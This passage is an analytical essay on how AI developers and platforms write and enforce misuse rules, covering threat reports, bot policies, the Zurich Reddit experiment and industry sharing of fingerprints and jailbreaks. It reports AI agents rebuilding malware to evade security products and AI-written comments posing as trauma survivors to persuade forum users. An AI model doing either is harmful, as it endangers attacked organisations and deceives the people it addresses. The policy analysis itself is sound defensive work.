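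Rijo also noticed that Anthropic can now restrict customers if it "suspects" a violation, whereas it previously reserved the right to do so if it "learned" of one. This should let Anthropic act sooner, but also lead to more mistakes. The possible penalties now include warnings and limits, which would harm a wrongly suspected customer less than closing their account.

Anthropic presents the policy as about how people use its products, but some of its rules depend on who the customer is. Some government customers can negotiate different restrictions, and users may not give people in unsupported regions access to Claude.

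The update schedule also affects how long a new rule takes. Anthropic describes its policy updates as yearly, but by the dates Rijo lists, the last two gaps between versions were 446 and 423 days, or about 14 months each. If tactics appear at random moments in a 14-month cycle, the next version comes seven months later on average, however quickly anyone drafts it. The deceptive-campaign section took effect between 43 and 72 days after the September report, depending on the report's exact date, which is at most half the delay of the hacking section. But the operations in the report went back as far as December 2025, and the yearly update happened to be due.

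### OpenAI's shorter rules

OpenAI has moved towards more general rules. Its 2023 policy listed many specific prohibitions, including malware and military uses. In January 2024 it replaced much of the list with broad instructions, such as not using its services to harm yourself or others, and gave weapons and breaches of computer security as examples. A spokesperson said the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. The change also removed the explicit ban on military use, as The Intercept reported within days. In October 2025 OpenAI merged its separate product rules into a single list, which covers malicious cyber activity in a phrase, while Anthropic's policy has a whole section on it.

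OpenAI published its first threat report in February 2024, 14 months before Anthropic did. Working with Microsoft, it had closed accounts linked to five state-affiliated groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. By October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since that first report. It said these networks violated its existing policies, and it presented that month's policy rewrite as a way to give all its products the same rules, not as a response to a particular case.

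OpenAI's broad wording needs fewer revisions and lets the company act on the first case of a new tactic. Anthropic could also act on a first case, because its older policies already contained general bans. Anthropic's detailed wording gives customers a clearer idea of what they may not do, and competitors can copy it. Neither company's wording helps much against somebody who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

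### What threat reports reveal

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include hacking, fraud, surveillance and *distillation*, which means training one AI model on another's answers.

A report like this can show rule-writers how a tactic has changed. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations. It used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. In most of the hacking operations in the report, AI carried out or coordinated attacks, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. A rule that banned asking a chatbot to write malware would cover only a small part of this activity.

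The report also gives a rough idea of how quickly a tactic can spread. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out autonomous attacks. By the following August, it had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and publicly available software now reproduces much of it. The spread took about nine months, less than the gap between Anthropic's last two policies.

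Better wording would not solve some problems. In one case, criminals stole a company's API key, the code that lets a customer's software use an AI model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The customer was a victim, and the thieves had no agreement with the developer to break. The developer needed a way to notice that someone else was using the key. Anthropic says it shares intelligence from such cases with authorities and other companies where appropriate, which may help them recognise the same attackers.

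### Which cases companies disclose

Outsiders know about these operations mainly because a company chose to describe them. A developer could pick cases that show off its investigators or make its models look powerful, and leave out the ones it handled badly. Anthropic acknowledges that it selects cases. In 2025 it called its examples "representative of broader patterns" and mentioned other activity it had left out. In 2026 it wrote that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found.

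A company can't report operations it never detects. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models in the period, apart from one case of distillation. Its safeguards may have stopped attackers, but attackers may also have preferred other models or hidden themselves better.

Some outside evidence supports the published cases. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own account of a method the espionage group had used to reach its victims. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented or badly misread that part of the case, though it can't show what Anthropic omitted.

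A random sample would better show how common misuse is, and Anthropic has published limited results from one. In *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), the company reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from a single week contained requests that broke its election rules. If that percentage refers to the whole sample, it comes to five conversations. A count that small can vary so much by chance that the true rate could be a third of the reported one or more than twice as high.

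Since about 0.51% of conversations concerned elections or voting, the same five are one in 50,000 of all conversations but roughly one in 255 of those about elections. Either rate suggests that violations are rarer than a report full of spies and propaganda offices might imply. But the count depends on what Anthropic's own tools recognised as a violation. Its figures on political conversations also cover its consumer app, while the operator of a large influence campaign may prefer to connect software directly to the model. And a count of conversations is a poor measure of harm, because a single customer in the 2025 report engaged with tens of thousands of people.

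The seriousness of the selection problem depends on how the reports are used. One well-documented network of fake news sites is enough to justify a rule against such networks, because nobody needs to know how many exist before forbidding them. But the same case is almost useless for judging whether such networks are becoming more common or deserve more staff than ordinary fraud. OpenAI's count of more than 40 networks has the same weakness, since it would rise if the company hired more investigators, even if misuse were falling. Developers could address much of this problem by publishing how they choose their cases and how many accounts they close under each rule.

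## Rules for automated accounts

Platforms were writing rules about bots long before software could hold a conversation, so the misuse of automated accounts has a longer record than most kinds of AI abuse. Many automated accounts are useful, such as those that post earthquake warnings, undo vandalism or delete spam. Rules have to allow these accounts while stopping those that pose as members of the public.

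### Four designs

Suppose a discussion forum has a bot that posts storm warnings, a volunteer moderator who deletes spam with a script, and a marketing firm that runs fifty fake accounts to praise a diet pill. The forum could ban all automation, or allow bots only through an approved interface, a channel for software that the forum can monitor, limit or switch off. It could also allow any bot that carries a label, or ask for proof that a person is present only when an account behaves suspiciously.

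| Design | What it catches | What it costs honest users | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban | Any bot that moderators recognise | The storm warnings and the moderator's script | The firm hides its bots, or pays someone to paste in the text |
| Approved interface | Bulk posting through the official channel | Developers need permission and may have to pay | The firm's software operates an ordinary web browser instead |
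| Label | Bots whose owners are willing to admit it | Partly automated accounts may get a misleading label | The firm never applies for one |
| Human check | Accounts with nobody at the keyboard | People wrongly suspected must prove themselves | One employee passes the check for all fifty accounts |

Requiring bots to carry a label helps moderators, although it may look like the weakest design because it depends on honesty. An unlabelled bot breaks the rule whatever it posts, so a moderator no longer has to show that its comments about diet pills, for example, are deceptive. The moderator still has to show that software wrote or posted them, which is difficult. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame got a test bot to post on all eight platforms they tried in 2024.

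### From Wikipedia's approvals to the EU's AI Act

Wikipedia's community began writing a bot policy after a helpful bot disrupted other editors' work. In October 2002, an editor named Derek Ramsey used a program to create about 30,000 articles on American towns from census data. The new articles swamped the list of recent changes, which other editors watched for vandalism.

Today someone who wants to run a bot on the English Wikipedia describes its task on a public page. A member of the volunteer Bot Approvals Group usually authorises a short trial, and other editors can inspect the results before the group decides. The bot needs an account separate from its owner's. Reviewing bots takes volunteers' time, but a mistake does little lasting damage, because every edit is public and anyone can reverse it.

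The policy also covers people who edit like bots. If someone makes careless changes at high speed, it does not matter whether they made them with a bot, with a script or by hand. Editors can therefore stop the damage without first proving how the person did it.

On Twitter (now X), the problem was instead large numbers of accounts acting together. On 21 February 2018, about 15 months after the US election in which Russian operators had used fake accounts, Twitter told developers that their software could no longer post identical or very similar messages from several accounts at once, or make many accounts like, repost or follow in unison. Developers had until 23 March to comply. Someone with a single bot could carry on as before, and Twitter exempted emergency and weather alerts.

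In July 2018 Twitter also began requiring developers to apply for access to its interface, and it said it had removed more than 143,000 apps between April and June. But the company could use the same control to shut out legitimate users. In early 2023, under new ownership, Twitter withdrew most free access. That April, some weather and public transport agencies could no longer post automatic alerts, a kind of message the 2018 rules had protected. Twitter restored free access for public services in May.

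Mastodon, a social network made up of independently run servers, added a bot flag in May 2018. An account's owner ticks a box, and a badge appears on the profile. The software also identifies the account to other servers as a "Service" instead of a "Person". Ticking the box takes little effort, but the flag doesn't expose bots whose owners leave the box unticked to deceive people. No central company checks whether owners tick it, although a server's administrator can require it and close accounts that don't comply.

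California's bot law, signed on 28 September 2018 and in force since 1 July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot does not violate the law. An early version of the bill would also have required platforms to investigate reported bots within 72 hours. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people would use such reports to silence real users, and legislators removed the requirement.

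The law that remained is narrow. It defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person", so an operator who approves every post has a good argument that the law doesn't apply. It also doesn't cover deception unrelated to sales or votes, such as a bot that befriends lonely people for an experiment.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems meant to interact with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that software can detect, though systems already on the market had until December 2026 to comply. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake, or who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose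 that the content is AI-made. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The duty about published text does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This makes sense for a newspaper that drafts with a chatbot, but a manipulator on a discussion forum could review every comment and still deceive everyone who reads them, as a group of researchers had already demonstrated.

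### The Zurich experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with more than 3.8 million subscribers, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user whose mind has changed awards the commenter a "delta". A team from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there to see whether they would change people's minds. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) gives the dates of the experiment as November 2024 to March 2025.

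The team used one language model to guess a person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, then gave these guesses to the models writing the replies. The identities the accounts claimed included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The team made 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025).

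The forum's rules already prohibited the experiment's AI comments. The CMV Mod Team (2025) told users about the experiment in *META* on 26 April 2025, saying that the forum allowed neither bots nor undisclosed AI content and that every comment in the experiment broke Rule 5. The researchers had admitted this when they wrote to the moderators in March. Because the rule already existed, the failure was in enforcing it.

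Reddit's automatic filters caught more of the research team's accounts than its moderators or users did. The team set up 34 accounts, and the filters "shadowbanned" 21 of them, hiding their posts without notifying the team. That left 13, the same number the moderators listed as still active. The filters were meant to catch spam, however, and nobody connected the accounts with one another. The team's draft paper reported that none of the forum's users had raised the possibility that AI wrote the comments. The moderators found out only because the researchers told them.

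The researchers nevertheless objected to the word "bots", arguing that it was inaccurate because a person had reviewed and posted each comment. They might well be right under California's definition, but the objection made no difference on this forum because its rule also covered undisclosed AI content.

A moderator also argued, in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), that the accounts had broken Reddit's sitewide rule against misleadingly impersonating an individual or entity. That is something of a stretch, because the accounts posed as kinds of people, such as abuse survivors, and apparently not as anybody in particular. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, says more broadly that the user agreement and Reddit's own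 rules prohibited the experiment. He adds that the company had not known about it and had banned all the accounts.

The university had a chance to prevent this. Its ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the lead researcher received a formal warning, but the committee still thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The story then reached the press, and within days the researchers decided not to publish. Public embarrassment swayed these academics, who had careers to protect, but it probably wouldn't deter an anonymous marketing firm.

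### Reddit's labels and human checks

On 25 March 2026, 333 days after the moderators' announcement, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced new rules for the whole site under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Accounts that use automation in permitted ways now carry an [App] label. Reddit may ask an account that seems automated to confirm that a person is behind it, and may restrict the account if it can't. PPC Land (2026) adds that Reddit will make bots easier to report and will treat comments calling out a suspected bot as another signal.

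Reddit used to label the content that some apps posted, but from 31 March the label appeared on the account's profile instead, as Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) explains. Apps built with Reddit's own tools have one version of the label and other automated accounts have another. Developers who registered before the end of June could qualify for a payment if they moved their apps to Reddit's tools. Reddit also encourages people to keep automation on a separate account, much as Wikipedia requires. Otherwise, a moderator who writes every comment by hand but deletes spam with a script could get a label suggesting that a machine writes the comments.

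These measures would probably not have stopped the Zurich team. It would not have registered for a label, since it thought disclosure would ruin the study. Its accounts were not especially busy either. If the 13 surviving accounts had written all 1,783 comments over four months, each would have averaged little more than one a day. Even if Reddit had become suspicious and checked that a human was behind each account, the accounts would have passed, because a researcher was posting every comment.

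Huffman also declined to make a sitewide rule about AI-written text, so a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer breaks no general Reddit rule. Individual forums can still forbid it, as r/changemyview does, but few have. Lloyd and colleagues found that rules about AI were less common in forums devoted to social support, where a false story of abuse seems especially bad.

The Zurich experiment may have led Reddit to introduce the new label sooner, but there is no good evidence that the label depended on it. Social Media Today presents the label as a result of the backlash against the experiment, and Huffman did announce plans for human checks in May 2025, soon after the experiment became public. But the reasons he gave then, as quoted by Social Media Today, included "evolving regulatory requirements" and the need in some places to know whether a user is an adult. The 2026 announcement also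 mentioned AI agents that browse the web, a problem that would have existed without the experiment. The article that credits the backlash also suggests that Reddit may have approved the study, which Lee had explicitly denied.

Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, but this figure does not prove that enforcement is strict. PPC Land corrected its own article to say that the removals were a long-standing operation, not an effect of the new policy. The figure also excludes bots that Reddit doesn't detect, and its filters missed 13 of the Zurich accounts.

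### Proof of a person, and its price

Reddit described three ways to confirm that an account has a person behind it, and they differ in what they prove. A *passkey* is a login credential stored on a phone, computer or security key, which the owner unlocks with a fingerprint, a code or a touch. It requires no name or document. But one person could use passkeys to confirm fifty accounts. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* quotes Reddit as saying that a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something".

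Biometric services such as World ID, which scans a person's iris, aim to show that someone is a unique person without revealing their name. Government identity documents give stronger evidence, but Reddit calls checking them the least secure, least private and least preferred method, and plans to do it only where the law requires it, as in the UK and Australia. Reddit says that, whichever service it uses, it will not receive the person's identity or share their Reddit activity with the service.

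In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) describe how such a system could work. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that someone is a real person and gives them one credential. When that person joins a forum, their phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The forum receives a code unique to that person on that forum. If they sign up again, the forum receives the same code, so it can count their accounts. Another website receives a different code, so the two sites can't use the codes to link the person's accounts.

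A credential that limits how many accounts each person can have would have hampered the Zurich team far more than a passkey. If a forum allowed five accounts per person, the team would have needed seven people's credentials for its 34 accounts. A fraudster could still buy or rent credentials, and a person with a genuine one could still let software write every post, because the credential does not show who or what wrote it.

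The limit also has drawbacks for honest people. Someone who asks for advice about a violent partner may want an account that nobody, including the forum, can connect with their usual one. A forum that recognises each returning person takes away some of that freedom, even if it never learns their name. A mistaken ban also becomes much harder to escape, because the person's new account would carry the same code. The issuer also gains a worrying amount of power, since anyone it turns away loses access to every site that requires a credential.

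Selective checks spare most users, but somebody has to decide whom to suspect. Reddit had 121.4 million daily users at the end of 2025. If it wrongly challenged one in a thousand of them, about 121,000 people would have to prove that they are human. One Reddit user said she had lost an Instagram account this way and did not get it back even after sending videos of herself. Others worried that people would report accounts with unpopular opinions as bots to trigger a check. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had raised a similar objection to the California bill eight years earlier.

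A light check, such as a passkey, seems reasonable when an account looks odd. Proof of individuality is easier to justify where numbers matter, as in a vote or a petition, because fifty accounts can do damage that one cannot. A debating forum falls in between, because a single account can mislead readers with a false story, but 34 accounts can also create the impression of a crowd.

### Accounts and content at X, Instagram and Facebook

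Rules about accounts cover who or what operates an account, or whom it supposedly represents, while rules about content cover how someone made a particular post. The two are easy to confuse because the same account often raises both questions.

| | A person made the post | AI made the post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A person operates the account** | An ordinary user | An invented influencer, or the Zurich accounts |
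| **Software operates the account** | A bot that reposts a newspaper's headlines | An AI agent that writes and posts by itself |

X's changes in 2026 mostly concerned how accounts operate. In January it cut off apps that paid users to post, which had encouraged large numbers of AI-written replies. In February it restricted replies sent through its programming interface, so that software could generally reply only to someone who had mentioned or quoted its account. This still allowed chatbots that answer questions on request, while blocking bots that reply to strangers uninvited. Spammers can get round both measures by having software operate a browser, so X also has to detect them. In July it posted live updates for 24 hours on its campaign against chatbot spam. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) describes the updates as a look at how the spam evolves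 and how X counters it. Like the AI developers' threat reports, they can't establish how much spam got through.

On 31 August 2026, Instagram announced that it would limit the reach of profiles that feature AI-generated people without disclosing it. It also changed the label for such profiles from "AI creator", which could have described a real person who makes videos about AI, to "AI-generated profile" (MediaPost, *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*, 2026). The rule has little to do with automation. It applies to a profile built around an AI-generated person even if a human chooses every picture and types every caption, but it does not cover an automated account that posts AI-made landscapes. Bell (2026), in *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*, notes that Instagram was not cracking down on other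 kinds of AI "slop".

Facebook announced rules for both content and accounts at the start of December, according to *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026). Under the content rule, Facebook stops recommending a realistic AI-generated post if it detects that the creator has not labelled it. It tells the creator, who can add the label or ask for a review. Under the account rule, a Page that regularly features an AI-generated person must carry an "AI-generated Page" label or lose reach. If somebody repeatedly fails to label posts, Facebook can restrict their whole profile or Page. Instagram introduced a similar content rule at about the same time.

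Reduced reach is a mild penalty, which suits a rule enforced by imperfect software. If the software mistakes a photographer's real picture for an artificial one, the photographer loses some of their audience until a review but keeps their account. Reduced reach does little against fraud, however, because a scammer who sends private messages from a fake profile may not need recommendations.

Neither Meta rule would reliably cover the Zurich accounts. Their comments were text, and Facebook's content rule covers realistic images, video and audio. Reddit has a rule about automation but none about AI text. A team that types in a chatbot's words by hand could therefore post without breaking the new rules on any of these sites, although older bans on fake accounts might still apply.

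### When a bot rule shuts out competitors

A company that writes rules about bots may also run its own bot. Meta owns WhatsApp and offers an assistant, Meta AI, on it. Other firms, including OpenAI, used to reach WhatsApp users through an interface for businesses. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms to exclude general-purpose AI assistants starting 15 January 2026, which left Meta AI as the only one on WhatsApp.

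Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants* explains that the new terms restricted AI providers when AI was the main service on offer. An online travel agent could still use a chatbot to answer customers' questions, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT. Meta said that general-purpose chatbots put a heavy load on a system meant for businesses to talk to their customers. Meta did not need to accuse the providers of deception, and people who messaged ChatGPT generally knew it was an AI.

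Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms in December 2025, and Brazil's did the same in January, though Meta fought that order in court. The European Commission had opened its own investigation in December. In March 2026 Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee equivalent to the ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days on the terms that applied before October (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

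That was 145 days after the exclusion took effect, which is fast for a competition case. For the first time since 2019, the Commission used its power to issue temporary orders before finishing an investigation. Ribera, the commissioner responsible, argues in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that rivals might otherwise have left the market before any final decision. The order will last until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

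Meta said it would appeal. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) quotes its complaint that OpenAI and other very large companies would now get for free a product that European businesses pay for. Meta has a point that heavy users should probably contribute to the cost. Ribera said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain, but did not give figures that would let outsiders judge.

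The Commission's full decision, published in October, rejected Meta's arguments that technical pressure justified the exclusion and that rivals did not need WhatsApp, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The second argument may matter most on appeal. EU courts have traditionally made a dominant company share its facilities only if a rival cannot do without them, and people can use ChatGPT without WhatsApp. But in a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court relaxed that requirement for platforms that a company built for others to use. The Commission therefore stressed that Meta had developed this interface for third parties and had previously kept it open to them. If that reasoning survives, companies might avoid such disputes by never opening their interfaces.

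A rule can help the company that writes it without being a bad rule. Reddit earned $690 million from advertising in the last quarter of 2025 and also licenses its users' conversations to AI developers, so it has an obvious financial reason to keep bots from posing as people. Its users want much the same thing. The WhatsApp terms are more suspicious because they excluded Meta's rivals based on the kind of service they offered, but left Meta's own assistant in place. If the problem had been heavy traffic, Meta could have set the same traffic limit for every chatbot, including travel agents' chatbots. Similar disputes are likely as AI agents begin to shop and browse on the sites of companies that may have their own agents to sell.

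## Sharing warnings and fingerprints between companies

In the invented case of the ten voice-software firms, 183 of the 275 days passed between the first firm's ban and the sixth's. Part of that time goes to drafting and approval, but much of it may pass while each firm learns about the fraud from its own customers. If the first firm told the others what it had found, such as the wording of the calls and the payment card behind the accounts, they could start looking for the same customer the next day. All ten presumably ban fraud already, so they could act before writing a specific rule, and the warning may prompt them to write one sooner.

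### Email blocklists

Mail operators began working this way in the late 1990s. In 1997 Paul Vixie, an American internet engineer, started the Realtime Blackhole List, a list of internet addresses that sent spam or helped spammers. A subscriber's mail server looked up the address of each computer that tried to deliver mail and could refuse the message if the address was listed. The lookup soon ran through the domain name system, the internet's directory of names and addresses, so it was quick and needed little new software. If one operator reported a spammer and the list's maintainers agreed, every subscriber could refuse the spammer's mail almost at once.

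The first federal law on spam, the CAN-SPAM Act, took effect on 1 January 2004, more than six years later. (Some states moved sooner, starting with Nevada in 1997.)

Subscribers also adopted the list's rule. A small college could apply Vixie's criteria by changing a setting, without having to define spam, collect evidence or argue with each sender itself. If it later found the criteria too strict, it could switch to another list or let particular senders through.

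Spammers got around the lists by moving to new addresses and later by sending mail through other people's hijacked computers. Maintaining a list also carried legal risk. In 2006 a marketing company called e360 won a default judgment of about $11.7 million in an American court against Spamhaus, a British blocklist operator that had stopped contesting the case. After five more years of litigation, an appeals court cut the award to three dollars.

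### How a fingerprint finds a copy

Internet addresses are easy to put on a list, but pictures are harder to list because people alter them as they pass them on. An ordinary digital fingerprint, or *hash*, changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. A *perceptual hash* changes only a little when the picture changes a little, so software can recognise a shrunk or compressed copy.

PDQ, an algorithm that Meta has released for anyone to use, turns a photo into a 256-bit fingerprint. According to the documentation for one version on pkg.go.dev, the software shrinks the photo, converts it to grey and smooths it down to 64 by 64 pixels. It then describes the broad pattern of light and dark with 256 numbers and turns each number into a one or a zero, depending on whether it is above or below the median.

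To compare two photos, the software counts the bits that differ between their fingerprints. According to PDQ's specification, as quoted in the documentation, two photos match if they differ in 31 bits or fewer. Unrelated photos differ in about 128 of the 256 bits, because each bit has roughly an even chance of agreeing. The middle rows of this table are invented examples.

| Compared with the original | Differing bits | Match? |
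| --- | --- | --- |
| The same file | 0 | Yes |
| A smaller, compressed copy | 20 | Yes |
| A heavily cropped copy | 60 | No |
| An unrelated photo | About 128 | No |

A higher threshold would catch the cropped copy, but it would also produce more false matches. If every bit were an independent coin toss, two unrelated photos would fall within 31 bits of each other about once in 10^37 comparisons. At a threshold of 80, it would happen about once in a billion. A service that checks a billion uploads a day against a million fingerprints makes 10^15 comparisons, so it would get around a million false matches daily. Real photos produce even more false matches than this calculation predicts, since many of them share a layout, such as a bright sky above dark ground.

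Hash sharing can stop a known fake from spreading to more websites, but it works only on copies. If somebody uses AI to make a second fake picture of the same person, its fingerprint will usually be far from the first one's, so companies won't get a match until someone finds the new picture and adds it to a list. Hash sharing therefore doesn't stop a tool that makes a new fake for each website.

### Christchurch and the incident protocol

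Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of fingerprints of terrorist material in December 2016. In June 2017 they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which took over the database. A member that removes a propaganda video can add the video's fingerprint, and the other members can then search for copies. Each member decides what to do with a match under its own rules.

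On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched live. In the next 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, 1.2 million of them during upload and the other 300,000 after they had appeared on the site. People had cut the video, added borders or filmed it playing on another screen. Facebook shared fingerprints of more than 800 visibly different versions with other companies.

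The attack also exposed a gap in the database's rules. The database ordinarily covered material from groups under United Nations sanctions, which did not include a white supremacist acting alone. GIFCT widened the scope and wrote a *content incident protocol* for attacks that the perpetrators broadcast. When GIFCT activates the protocol, it alerts its members, who add fingerprints of the footage under a label for that attack and stay in contact until the copying slows.

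GIFCT first activated the protocol on 9 October 2019, the day a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, while streaming on Twitch, a live video site. That was 208 days after the Christchurch attack. GIFCT activated it again on 14 May 2022, the day of a racist mass shooting at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York.

A video can spread widely before even a same-day response begins. Twitch cut off the Buffalo stream within two minutes of the first shots, but a viewer had already saved it. One copy on Streamable, a smaller video site, drew more than three million views before the site took it down. To judge the protocol, outsiders would need to know how many minutes passed before the alert went out, the first fingerprint arrived and each member began blocking matches. Faster responses would still do little about copies on sites that don't use the database.

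### Fingerprints made by victims

A company is usually the first to find a terrorist video, but the first to know about an intimate picture may be the person it shows, who has good reason not to send it to anyone. In 2017 Facebook tested a scheme in Australia that many people found hard to accept. People worried about a former partner sent the company their own nude photos, and an employee looked at each one before the company fingerprinted it.

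StopNCII, which the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline launched with Meta in December 2021, lets adults report non-consensual intimate images (NCII) without sharing the pictures themselves. The user chooses a picture on their own phone or computer, and software on the device computes its fingerprint and sends only that. Participating companies, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit and Pornhub, compare the fingerprint with what their users post. One report therefore reaches all of them, possibly before anyone has posted the picture.

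The service also accepts sexual deepfakes, but the victim needs a copy to fingerprint, so someone who has only heard that a classmate made fake nudes of her can't use it.

To protect privacy, StopNCII never sees the picture, so it can't tell an intimate photo from an embarrassing but lawful photo of a politician. The participating company has to catch mistakes and misuse by looking at a match before removing it. A company that removes matches automatically, perhaps to meet a legal deadline for intimate images, would lose that check.

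### What AI developers exchange

AI developers mostly see requests, so fingerprints of finished pictures are less useful to them. They gain more from telling each other how people get past their safeguards. The main channel for this is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All its members had signed a voluntary sharing agreement by 28 March 2025.

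The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members can share. The first is weaknesses in models, including *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The second is threats, such as the methods of people who try to break into or manipulate a model. The third is warnings about dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or hacking. Before the agreement, the forum had already put researchers at other firms in touch about OpenAI's threat reports and jailbreaks that Anthropic published.

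A shared jailbreak can be more useful than a fingerprint because it can help a developer block jailbreaks that nobody has tried yet, while PDQ can't recognize a new picture. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) permits recipients to use shared material to generate artificial training data for fixing known safety gaps. A developer can therefore produce hundreds of variations of one jailbreak and train its model to refuse them all.

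There is little evidence of results. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the progress update the forum published in February 2026, nearly 11 months after announcing the agreement, reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The forum said this had supported members' efforts to make models safer. It also said it had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful cyber and biological work. The May brief calls the first year "promising" and mentions concrete improvements. Neither document gives the number of warnings or the time between a warning and a fix, so outsiders can't tell how much time the agreement saved members.

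The agreement is also deliberately narrow, covering only large-scale dangers to public safety and national security. The forum argues that a tight scope brings together the people who work on a particular problem and spares them many irrelevant alerts, which seems right. But a voice-cloning fraud or a sexual deepfake would normally fall outside the agreement, and most firms that sell voice or image tools are not members. In February the forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of the most advanced models.

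### Government-backed centres

The US government has also set up a clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, for software flaws that AI systems have found. The White House (2026) announced it in July, about six weeks after an executive order called for it. AI developers and companies that run essential services use it to share information about these flaws, so that several teams don't waste time on the same one (Reuters, in Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026).

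Gold Eagle deals with software flaws, not misuse of AI, so a report on how criminals trick a chatbot might not belong there. But once a hospital has repaired a flaw, an attacker can't use it, even with an open-weight model, which is one advantage Gold Eagle has over everything the developers share among themselves.

The repair is still up to the hospital. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes the programme as coordinating companies rather than ordering them to fix anything, and notes that officials had not explained how it would protect sensitive data. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had oversold the programme but that it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

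A centre more directly concerned with AI misuse has been slower to develop. In 2025 the White House ordered an AI Information-Sharing and Analysis Center, modelled on the bodies that banks and hospitals already use to share warnings about hackers. In February 2026 the official responsible said talks were continuing but did not know when they would finish, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

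### The "content cartel" criticism

Suppose ten websites each wrongly remove one harmless picture in a thousand. If they decide separately, a photographer who loses a picture on one site will almost certainly still have it on the other nine, but if they all remove whatever is on a shared list, the picture disappears from all ten. Evelyn Douek made this kind of argument in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), an essay on companies that jointly decide what to remove without adequate outside oversight. The large companies that build such a system also tend to set its standards, and smaller ones adopt them because they can't afford to check.

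Douek also objects that outsiders can't inspect the lists and that people have no good way to challenge an entry. These problems matter most when context decides whether a post is acceptable. A terrorist group may post a video of an execution to attract recruits, and a human rights group may post the same video as evidence of a crime. The two files have the same fingerprint, so a match can't be used to tell them apart.

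GIFCT's main reply is that its members make their own decisions about each match. This is formally true, and a large company with thousands of moderators can do it, but a site with three will probably trust the list, since that is why it joined. The companies also have a reason to keep the fingerprints secret, because a propagandist with access to them could keep editing a video until it no longer matched. An independent auditor could still draw a random sample of entries, look at the underlying material and publish the error rate without revealing the fingerprints.

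The email blocklists handle appeals better in some respects. Anyone can look up an address on most of them, and a refused message often comes back with the name of the list responsible, so the sender knows whom to complain to. A website that blocks a picture because of a shared fingerprint could also tell the user which list it came from, without revealing the fingerprint.

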